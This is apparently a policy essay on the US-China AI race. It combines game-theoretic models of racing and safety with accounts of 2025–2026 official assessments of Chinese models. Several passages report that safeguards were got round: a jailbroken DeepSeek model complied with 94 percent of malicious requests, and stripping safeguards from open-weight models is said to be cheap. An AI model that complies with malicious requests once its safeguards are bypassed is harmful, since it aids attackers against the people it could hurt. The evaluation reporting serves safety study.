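Suppose American analysts report that China's lag in AI has fallen from eight months to four. An official who believes the deterrence model would speed up American work and tighten export controls, in case the narrower gap tempted Beijing to test American resolve. An official who believes the spiral model would suspect that Beijing had sped up because of earlier American controls, and would expect new controls to make it speed up again. They disagree about what Chinese leaders want and fear, which the four-month figure doesn't measure. For the same reason, Marshall's office studied how rivals saw the balance.

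Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when defence had the advantage over attack, and when each side could tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The second condition is hard to meet with AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or an intelligence agency break into them, and its test scores don't show which use its owner intends.

The incentive to race doesn't necessarily depend on the size of the gap. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. Another unit of capability is then worth the same to a country that is far ahead as to one that is far behind. In this model, both cut safety to the minimum, and even a perfect net assessment would not change their choices. Information about a rival's position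 can affect a race only if a country's gain from taking a risk depends on how far ahead or behind it is.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race in which the distance between competitors does matter. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

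A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. The paper gives the result without the algebra, which is short. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, because it has to make up the whole of the leader's advantage by taking fewer precautions. By going just below that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of almost s − Δ. By letting the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

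s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it goes up to that limit, or to complete safety if the limit is above 1:

s = min(1, Δ/e).

The follower chooses s − Δ, which makes the two teams' scores equal. The leader wins ties, but it would lose if it added any more precautions. Neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, so these choices form a Nash equilibrium.

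With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level below 0.1, which would give it a payoff of less than 0.1. It gets 0.1 from losing (0.2 × 0.5), so it doesn't try to win. If the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses 0.25 and the risk rises to 75 percent. A lead of 0.8 would let the leader choose complete safety.

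The follower never wins in this equilibrium. The danger comes from the leader, which cuts its precautions until overtaking isn't worth the risk to the follower. Lower enmity helps in the same way as a longer lead. If enmity (e) were 0.4, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for a safety level of 0.5.

### A leader that is wrong about its lead

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that a team either knows a capability or doesn't. They didn't consider a team that is confidently wrong, as the US Air Force was about Soviet missiles. The calculations below extend their two-team model to that case, keeping enmity at 0.8. They are not results from the paper.

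| True lead | Lead the leader believes it has | What the rival knows | Leader's safety | Winner | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The true lead | 0.50 | Leader | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | The true lead | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The true lead | 0.25 | Leader | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | The true lead and the leader's mistake | 0.50 | Rival | Just over 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | The true lead and the leader's mistake | 0.31 | Rival | About 89% |
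| 0.2 | 0.4 | The true lead, but not the leader's mistake | 0.50 | Rival | 95% |

A leader that thinks its lead is 0.2 when it is 0.4 adds 25 percentage points of risk, even though it would have won anyway. A leader that thinks its lead is 0.4 when it is 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives its rival a chance to win. A rival that knows the true gap can win with any safety level below 0.3, for a payoff of almost 0.3 instead of the 0.1 it would get from losing.

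The leader then loses the race because of its overconfidence, but the risk of disaster is just over 70 percent, slightly less than the 75 percent if the leader had known the truth. A small overestimate is much more dangerous than a large one, because a leader that believes its lead is 0.25 still cuts its precautions heavily, and the rival has to cut its own almost to nothing to overtake it.

The 70 percent figure also depends on the rival knowing what the leader has chosen. A rival that assumes the leader is well informed will expect to lose and choose a safety level of 0.05. It then wins unexpectedly, having taken almost no precautions.

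Officials who fear defeat will usually prefer to underestimate their lead, and threat inflation also makes the lead look smaller than it is. In this example, underestimating the lead is the worse mistake, even by the leader's own values. It lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25, while overestimating the lead lowers the payoff from 0.25 to about 0.06. With other numbers, overestimating the lead could be worse.

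The United States was ahead of Germany in developing an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, attribute part of the American project's haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

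### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. With no information, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows everyone's.

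Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. When μ is large, differences in capability tend to outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting safety. For two teams, the choices are:

- no information: s = μ/(2e)
- private information: s = x/(1 + e)
- public information: s = Δ/e for the leader

Safety can't go above 1 in any of them. With e = 0.8, the paper's formulas give these overall risks of disaster:

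| | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Private information | 63% | 27% | 12% |
| Public information | 59% | 35% | 24% |

A race is safest when teams don't know their own strength, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only ruin a win it would have had anyway.

Learning a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Suppose μ is 2 and two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own capability, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If they learn each other's, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety to 0.125, which raises the risk to 87.5 percent. Now suppose the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses safety of 0.56, for a risk of 44 percent. If it learns that its rival is 0.8 behind, it takes full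 precautions and the risk falls to zero.

The value of μ determines which effect is larger on average. With private information, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if the other team is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ². With public information, the winner takes risks whenever the race is close, and the chance of that falls only as 1/μ. Public information therefore becomes more dangerous than private information as μ grows, and with e = 0.8 this happens at a μ of about 1.5.

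The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, although the text includes an exception when μ and enmity are low. The exception also extends to rivals that aren't friendly. At μ = 1 and enmity of 0.8, the risk is 4 points lower with public information than with private.

With a secret net assessment, one side learns about both sides' capabilities, while the other may not know what its rival has learned or whether the assessment exists. None of the three situations matches this. CAISI's published evaluations are closer to public information, but only for models that companies have released.

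### Races that luck can decide

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues made their model more realistic by letting the weaker side get lucky. If one state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the race's decisiveness. When a state's score is ahead by 0.2, it has a 55 percent chance of winning at m = 1, 77 percent at m = 6 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, and the model turns into the earlier one. The rules about safety, disaster and enmity are the same.

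Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then raises the odds of winning by more. They also found that having no information is always at least as safe as having private information.

In the simulations with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, public information about capability was riskier than private information when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6. Close rivals who can see each other's capability cut safety to gain a small edge. As m falls, luck matters more and that edge is worth much less, so both sides quickly restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour more slowly.

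Whether it is wise to publish an accurate comparison therefore depends partly on m, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher later. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast fairly accurately how much longer the bomb would take, and by 1944 the project was using 0.4 percent of national output. If AI follows the same course, an accurate public comparison could reduce the incentive to race in the early years and increase it near the end.

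The paper also covers states that differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. If one cares less and takes fewer precautions, the other responds by taking fewer too. This is a practical reason to find out how worried a rival's leaders are about losing control of AI, as Moolenaar proposed in 2025.

The historical evidence for the model is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues present the space race as close, public and therefore risky, and South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a race that secrecy helped to prevent. They chose these cases to illustrate the model, not to test it. The missile gap, their example of private information, fits rather badly. States in the model don't know a rival's capability but do know the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is, whereas American analysts in 1960 had the range wrong.

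### Prizes for second place

Both models have a single winner. In AI, other developers have so far matched each leading system within months, so whoever comes second may lose much less than the word "race" implies. In the models this means a lower e, and the leader can take more safety precautions.

But a second developer is also a second possible source of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions count too. When nobody has any information, enmity is 0.9, and both sides' precautions count equally, each state chooses 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's precautions matter, unless safety was already at its maximum. This is because each side's precautions still slow it down just as much, but it gets only part of the benefit.

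A state's incentive to race also depends on how much its leaders believe they would gain by winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the argument for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, assumes that states know it could bring a decisive military advantage. A government that didn't know this would have no motive to race. An alarming assessment could therefore do more harm by convincing a rival that this advantage is possible than by revealing who is ahead.

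*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the size of the prize as a variable and gives two states a simpler choice. Each can pause, which is safe but slow, or race, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe gives both sides a loss of C, which can be much more than 1.

This table applies the paper's formulas to two states that learn one of them is ahead. It assumes the largest possible prize and a fairly predictable race, as the paper's first chart does.

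| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | States are level | One leads by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

Where the table gives two possibilities, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. At C = 5, the states no longer need that trust once they discover a gap. The leader is confident enough to pause whatever its rival does, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well. At C = 2, the leader still pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it. Discovering the same gap can therefore lead to a mutual pause or a one-sided race, depending on how bad both governments think a catastrophe would be.

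Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know the size of the gap between them. They suspect that a pause would be more stable if the states were uncertain about the gap, which would agree with Armstrong and colleagues, but they haven't shown this. Their result about uncertainty concerns how predictable the winner is once the gap is known.

### The price of safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by exactly one unit. Many writers on AI make a similar assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

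The assumption is easy to relax. Let each unit of safety cost k units of score instead of one. The same algebra as before then gives

s = min(1, Δ/(k × e)).

With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, halving k, the amount that safety sets a developer back, doubles the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, just as doubling its lead would. If some precautions help a developer, for example by making a model reliable enough to sell, k is negative for those precautions and the developer has no reason to skip them. Research that lowers k would also make mistakes about the lead less dangerous, because more leads would be large enough for full precautions.

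### Governments and their companies

A government can influence the safety of a private company's model through regulation and contracts, but it doesn't choose the level of safety itself. An American company may also worry most about an American rival.

With more than two teams, the leader faces a limit of Δ/e for each rival, and the lowest limit determines its safety. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.4 behind, with enmity of 0.8, and an American competitor is 0.05 behind, with enmity of 0.2. The limit is 0.5 for the Chinese developer and 0.25 for the American one, so the leader's safety is 0.25. A new assessment of the Chinese developer would change that only if it found a gap of less than 0.2. This too is an extension of the model.

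Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With public information and both e and μ at 0.8, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms shift towards speed and the risk rises. In markets above a critical size, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

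A government that worries only about the gap between its country's AI capabilities and a foreign rival's could misjudge the incentives to race at home. It could also strengthen those incentives by paying several domestic companies to compete.

### Races without a finish line

The models discussed so far end when someone wins. If development continues instead, each side can respond to what the other does and can use information for a second purpose, to check whether its rival has slowed down.

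*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Advancing increases a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. At some point the danger becomes high enough that each firm would stop if the other did. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they never go beyond that point. If they see them only after a long delay, a firm that stops may fall far behind before its rival notices, so both may keep going until the disaster happens.

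A modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, though, when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop. A firm may then prefer to continue while it waits for proof that the other has stopped, and quicker proof makes waiting more attractive. In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational enough to stop. The two can still stop together immediately if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the delay is between 0.56 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. If it is shorter, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon follow.

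In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises when the most capable model gets ahead of it. If the danger is slight, the firms race regardless of what they know about each other. If it is severe enough, they can limit themselves to the pace of safety research even when their progress is secret. At intermediate levels of danger, this restraint lasts only if hidden progress is discovered soon enough.

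A firm that secretly breaks its restraint gains a lead of L × (1 − g), where L is the time before its rival can see the new model and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If safety research moves at half that speed and models stay hidden for six months, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond. Published lags leave out the time that firms hold models before release, which affects their accuracy. Longer holding times also make it harder for either side to trust the other's restraint.

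Fudenberg and Koh seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues because the two papers are about different kinds of information. Knowing how close a rival is can make a leader cut safety in a race that somebody is about to win, whereas in a contest with no end, it can be reasonable to hold back if you know that a rival hasn't secretly accelerated. A single assessment may provide both kinds of information. Fudenberg and Koh modelled companies, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

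A wide gap doesn't always make a long contest safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids a risky technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version found that a larger gap lowered the risk when hostility was low and raised it when hostility was high.

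A lead also helps a country that is considering an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models verified limits on AI. In its model, the leading country has time to respond to cheating because the follower must first close the gap. A follower that depends little on technology spreading from elsewhere closes it faster. To judge how much time it had, the United States would need to know how quickly Chinese developers could advance without American models to learn from.

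## How AI assessments have entered US and Chinese policy

Governments in 2025 and 2026 were less orderly than those in the formal models, which learn how far ahead they are and then decide how much risk to take. American officials had many estimates of China's position in AI, but they sometimes began planning a response before the official estimate arrived, and they often drew the same conclusion from a long lead as from a short one. Chinese officials and newspapers also read the American claims and drew their own conclusions.

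### DeepSeek R1 and the first official test

Before CAISI existed, investors made their own judgment of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. They sold so many Nvidia shares that the company's market value fell by $600 billion, according to Benzinga. R1 was cheaper than similar American models, so investors presumably worried that AI companies would need fewer expensive chips.

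Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, told the House Science Committee that DeepSeek's R1 model had "caught Washington off guard", even though the company had published its research and was known to rely on American chips. He compared R1 to Huawei's 2023 smartphone, whose Chinese-made chip had also come as a surprise. Fist complained that Washington's first reaction to R1 relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of the model. He wanted a dedicated team of government experts to examine foreign models and chips before they made headlines. This is the best argument for official assessments, because without them a government has to rely on its rival's claims or the stock market's reaction.

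CAISI received instructions that June to compare American and foreign AI. By August senators were pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek. A letter from the Office of Senator Todd Young (2025) cited allegations that the company had helped China's military and shared user information with Beijing. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September, and Lutnick said in NIST's press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Tom's Hardware reports that he repeated the claim on X and added that DeepSeek lagged most in cyber and software engineering.

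Lutnick was right about those two fields, but "dominates" left out CAISI's finding that the gap was much smaller when models only had to answer questions. He also said DeepSeek's weakness showed why it was "dangerous and shortsighted" to rely on foreign AI, but weakness alone doesn't make a model dangerous. CAISI's safety tests would have supported his claim better. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

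Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, cited the evaluation's 94 percent figure to argue that Chinese developers take less care over safety, which was part of its case for a longer American lead. The evaluated model was about a year old by then, though the paper also cited a newer test of Kimi K2.5. In June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited the earlier evaluation in a letter about the government's need to test and understand frontier AI.

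The clearest decision against DeepSeek came in October 2026, more than a year after the evaluation, when the Department of Homeland Security barred the company's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems. The House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, praising the order on 19 October. He referred to the committee's own investigation, which had accused DeepSeek of spying, stealing and evading export controls. Those accusations don't depend on how good the model is, so if CAISI's work contributed to the order, its security findings probably mattered more than the capability lag.

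### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that the model beat every competitor except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Four days later, Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration were again trying to restrict Chinese models.

US officials had already considered similar measures in 2025, according to Guancha's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a Chinese account of the Axios story. The Commerce Department had thought about putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. It had also circulated a draft rule against Chinese open models, but officials who worried that it would stifle innovation stopped it. The White House had considered letting American companies use Chinese models only if they could guarantee security and accepted liability for leaked data. By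 July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, one of the advisers who favoured open competition, had left the White House.

Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that a complete ban would be almost impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. The restrictions could still work on large companies, which have lawyers and government contracts to consider.

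UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, after this debate had started and three days after the Axios report. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" to do this. He also said Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. US rules bar the sale of those chips to Chinese companies.

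Kratsios's complaint was about how Moonshot had made the model, and would have been much the same whether the model was two months behind or eight. It also gave the administration a way to act against Chinese companies without restricting all open-weight models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration was defending open development by the end of that week. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google, had signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Lobbying may have done more than the joint assessment to prevent a broad ban, though the two came too close together to separate their effects.

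The Treasury and the White House science office also discussed the milder step of making companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI varied by source. On 22 July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". On 31 July, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that China was about six months behind in cyber, citing the joint assessment, and 6 to 8 months behind overall. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind".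 DW wrote that China had gone from "up to five years behind" to a few months behind "in what seems like the blink of an eye".

Most of these figures have some basis. "Weeks" fits the Artificial Analysis index and six months fits the hacking tests, but few readers would have known that the figures measured different things. The six-month figure also circulated without the testers' warning that Kimi K3's margin of error was unusually large. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in Artificial Analysis' ranking as American companies released new models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

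### The House report on the six-month lead

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and Moolenaar, wrote in the foreword that the assumption of a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity". They based this on two September assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, one by NIST and one by Anthropic that compared its hacking ability with Mythos Preview's. The foreword doesn't name Anthropic.

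This is only partly right about the number of months. In July, UK AISI had estimated the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, so a lag of at least six months was never certain. But Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months, which suggests that the lag hadn't clearly fallen below six. The chairmen also described Mythos Preview as a model from "just five months earlier", counting to the date of Anthropic's report, which came a month after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

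The chairmen's objection to the word "safe" is stronger. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and they wrote that stripping out its safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. A six-month lag would give everyone else some time to prepare if only one government had the model, but criminals can get an open-weight model on the same day as the Chinese army. The chairmen cited a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A year earlier, Lutnick had described DeepSeek as far behind in cyber. Its models had improved since then, but an attacker doesn't need a frontier model to break into a bank.

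The chairmen compared Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee had warned about it in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argued that AI models would be even harder to remove, because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

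The comparison with phone networks is weaker on dependence, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the Chinese developer disappears, while a phone network needs spare parts and repairs. The chairmen answered that customers would also want the next model, and that the terms were already changing. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

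The press release for the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models, a stronger claim than the report's findings. One finding describes a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand dependence. Another is that companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open-weight model competed at the same price.

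According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The open-weight programme would add another American effort to the competition. Systematic evaluation would give Congress better numbers, and including a range with each number would improve them further. The report also has a classified annex, and the committees received secret briefings, so the chairmen may have had evidence for the six-month claim that outsiders can't judge.

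### The same advice from opposite estimates

The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (June 2026) opens with a clip of President Trump saying, "We are leading China by a lot." In other clips, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially" and that the United States must keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, notes that the administration often uses the race to explain its efforts to expand energy production and limit regulation of AI companies.

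*US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Bessent also said on 23 June that the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. At a Washington event two days later, Representative Brian Mast compared the United States to a superhero and China to a supervillain. In a letter quoted in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), Senator Tom Cotton wrote that the United States led in the most advanced closed models but that Chinese progress "highlights alarming gaps".

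These statements don't contradict one another, since a country can be well ahead and still have good reason to keep racing. But if a long lead and a short one both justify going faster, the size of the lead isn't the justification. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader allows more time for testing when its advantage grows, but none of these officials cited a comfortable lead as a reason to do so.

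The argument for export controls is similar. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. On this view, even a narrow gap is a reason to tighten the controls. Anthropic's explanation could be right, but it would look wrong if Washington closed the loopholes and the gap stayed the same for a year or two.

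*The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion essay by Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, combines two unrelated estimates. Rosen reports Stanford's 2.7 percent gap, then writes that the gap was previously in double digits and that some experts expected China to need more than seven months to catch up. The 2.7 percent and seven-month figures could both have been true on the same day, but a reader would think that seven months had shrunk to almost nothing. Rosen then argues for building data centres and strictly enforcing export controls.

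He also criticised Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted a moratorium on new data centres and had invited two Chinese academics to discuss AI risk in April. Bessent had objected to that meeting as well. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He was using the race as an argument against listening to Chinese researchers on safety, even though a race is one of the situations in which each side most needs to know how the other thinks about safety.

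### Who gains from which estimate

AI companies have a financial interest in how Washington judges the gap between US and Chinese models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Chinese open-weight models compete with them on price. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that some American companies privately admit to running Chinese models because they cost 5 percent as much. Tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation would hurt Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also published one of the two assessments that the House chairmen relied on for GLM-5.3.

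Nvidia has the opposite interest. It earns money whenever anyone runs a large model, and McGuire noted that Kimi K3 needs sophisticated chips, nearly all of them made by American firms. Nvidia signed the letter against restrictions, but Anthropic didn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote afterwards that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Guancha reports that an anonymous source close to the government had told Axios that unnamed leading laboratories or their allies proposed such bans every three to five months. OpenAI also sells closed models but signed the letter, so a company's business doesn't always predict its position.

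Officials also have an interest in what the assessments find. Lutnick's statement on DeepSeek began by crediting President Trump's AI Action Plan for the evaluation, so a good result for American models also reflected well on his department and the president. In his August letter, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain press reports that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models, and that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on Chinese censorship and propaganda. He also asked why CAISI kept losing its leaders. Collin Burns had led it for four days in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

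Khanna is an opposition politician, and he was asking about press reports, not presenting his own evidence. CAISI did publish its assessment of GLM-5.3 the following month. If the reports are true, though, only some evaluations were published, and outsiders don't know who chose them or why. An agency could mislead readers with accurate numbers if it published evaluations showing a long Chinese lag and withheld those showing a short one, or the reverse.

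### How China reads the American estimates

Chinese official media mostly treat American warnings as signs of weakness. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times on 21 July, quoted Chinese experts who thought a ban would expose problems in American AI and wouldn't stop China's progress. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed" for recommending tougher measures instead of dialogue.

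In September Huxiu republished a translation of *Red Lines*, a CNAS report on the security risks of Chinese AI, as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The headline described the report as a rare admission by American hawks of "losing on two fronts". It was misleading in much the same way as Lutnick's headline, but in China's favor. CNAS had put Chinese models 3 to 12 months behind, and the translated text says that the leading Chinese developers still trailed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

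The introduction, from the magazine Wenhua Zongheng, told readers that the report came from "confrontational" thinking and that the security threats it described were ultimately a way to lobby the American government to suppress China. It asked them to read critically. Chinese readers therefore got a detailed account of which Chinese capabilities worried Washington, along with an explanation of why that worry was hostile. This is how a security dilemma develops, with one side taking the other's precautions as evidence of hostility.

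The Chinese government's own replies have been defensive. After the accusations against Moonshot, the Commerce Ministry responded to American threats of investigations and sanctions in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. CSET, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

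Chinese security officials also cite American models as a threat. In a 13 September article, state security minister Chen Yixin named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT among AI models that could help people find and "weaponize" security flaws, ABC News reports. Two months later the House chairmen made nearly the same argument about GLM-5.3. Each side pointed to real hacking ability in the other's models, which was enough to alarm its own government without exaggeration.

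Chinese companies sound less confident than the state press. DeepSeek said its V4 Pro model was three to six months behind the frontier. Anthropic's paper reports that executives at top Chinese laboratories worry about falling further behind because they lack chips. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". After the release of Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun.

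Anthropic chose these quotations to support export controls, so they may not be typical. The company plausibly suggests that Chinese officials and state media call the controls useless to influence American policy. Executives also have motives, since a laboratory that complains about a chip shortage may get more chips or money from its government. But DeepSeek had no obvious reason to understate its model's capabilities in a technical report, so its estimate is probably better evidence of how Chinese developers see their position than anything in the Global Times.

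### The dispute over the word "race"

People who accept the race metaphor tend to worry most about being surprised. Fist argues that Washington will have to react to Chinese advances anyway and will react more sensibly if it has its own facts. McGuire wants to cut off China's access to American computing power, and he can make that case without inflating the threat. He told readers that Kimi K3 was further behind than Moonshot claimed, an example of how an honest assessment can correct a rival's exaggeration as well as one's own government's.

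Anthropic's paper instead argues that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and with fewer precautions, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, to give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. It also thinks Beijing would be more willing to discuss safety from a weaker position. The paper describes the competition as an ongoing contest for advantage, with no finish line.

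This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that the leader in the model chooses to use its lead to improve safety. The paper's three recommendations are to close loopholes in chip controls, defend models against distillation and promote American exports, and none commits an American developer to using the extra time for testing. A lead over China also wouldn't protect Anthropic from competition with OpenAI. Regulation could make all American companies slow down together, and a long lead might make regulation easier to pass. But so far, the officials who say the lead is large have used the race as a reason to regulate less.

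Jeffrey Ding, who argues that diffusion matters more than invention, attacked the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compared Anthropic's policy writing to religious dogma and accused the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". That charge is a little harsh, because the paper does discuss the objection that controls push China to innovate and acknowledges that estimates of the lead are uncertain, though neither point changes its recommendations.

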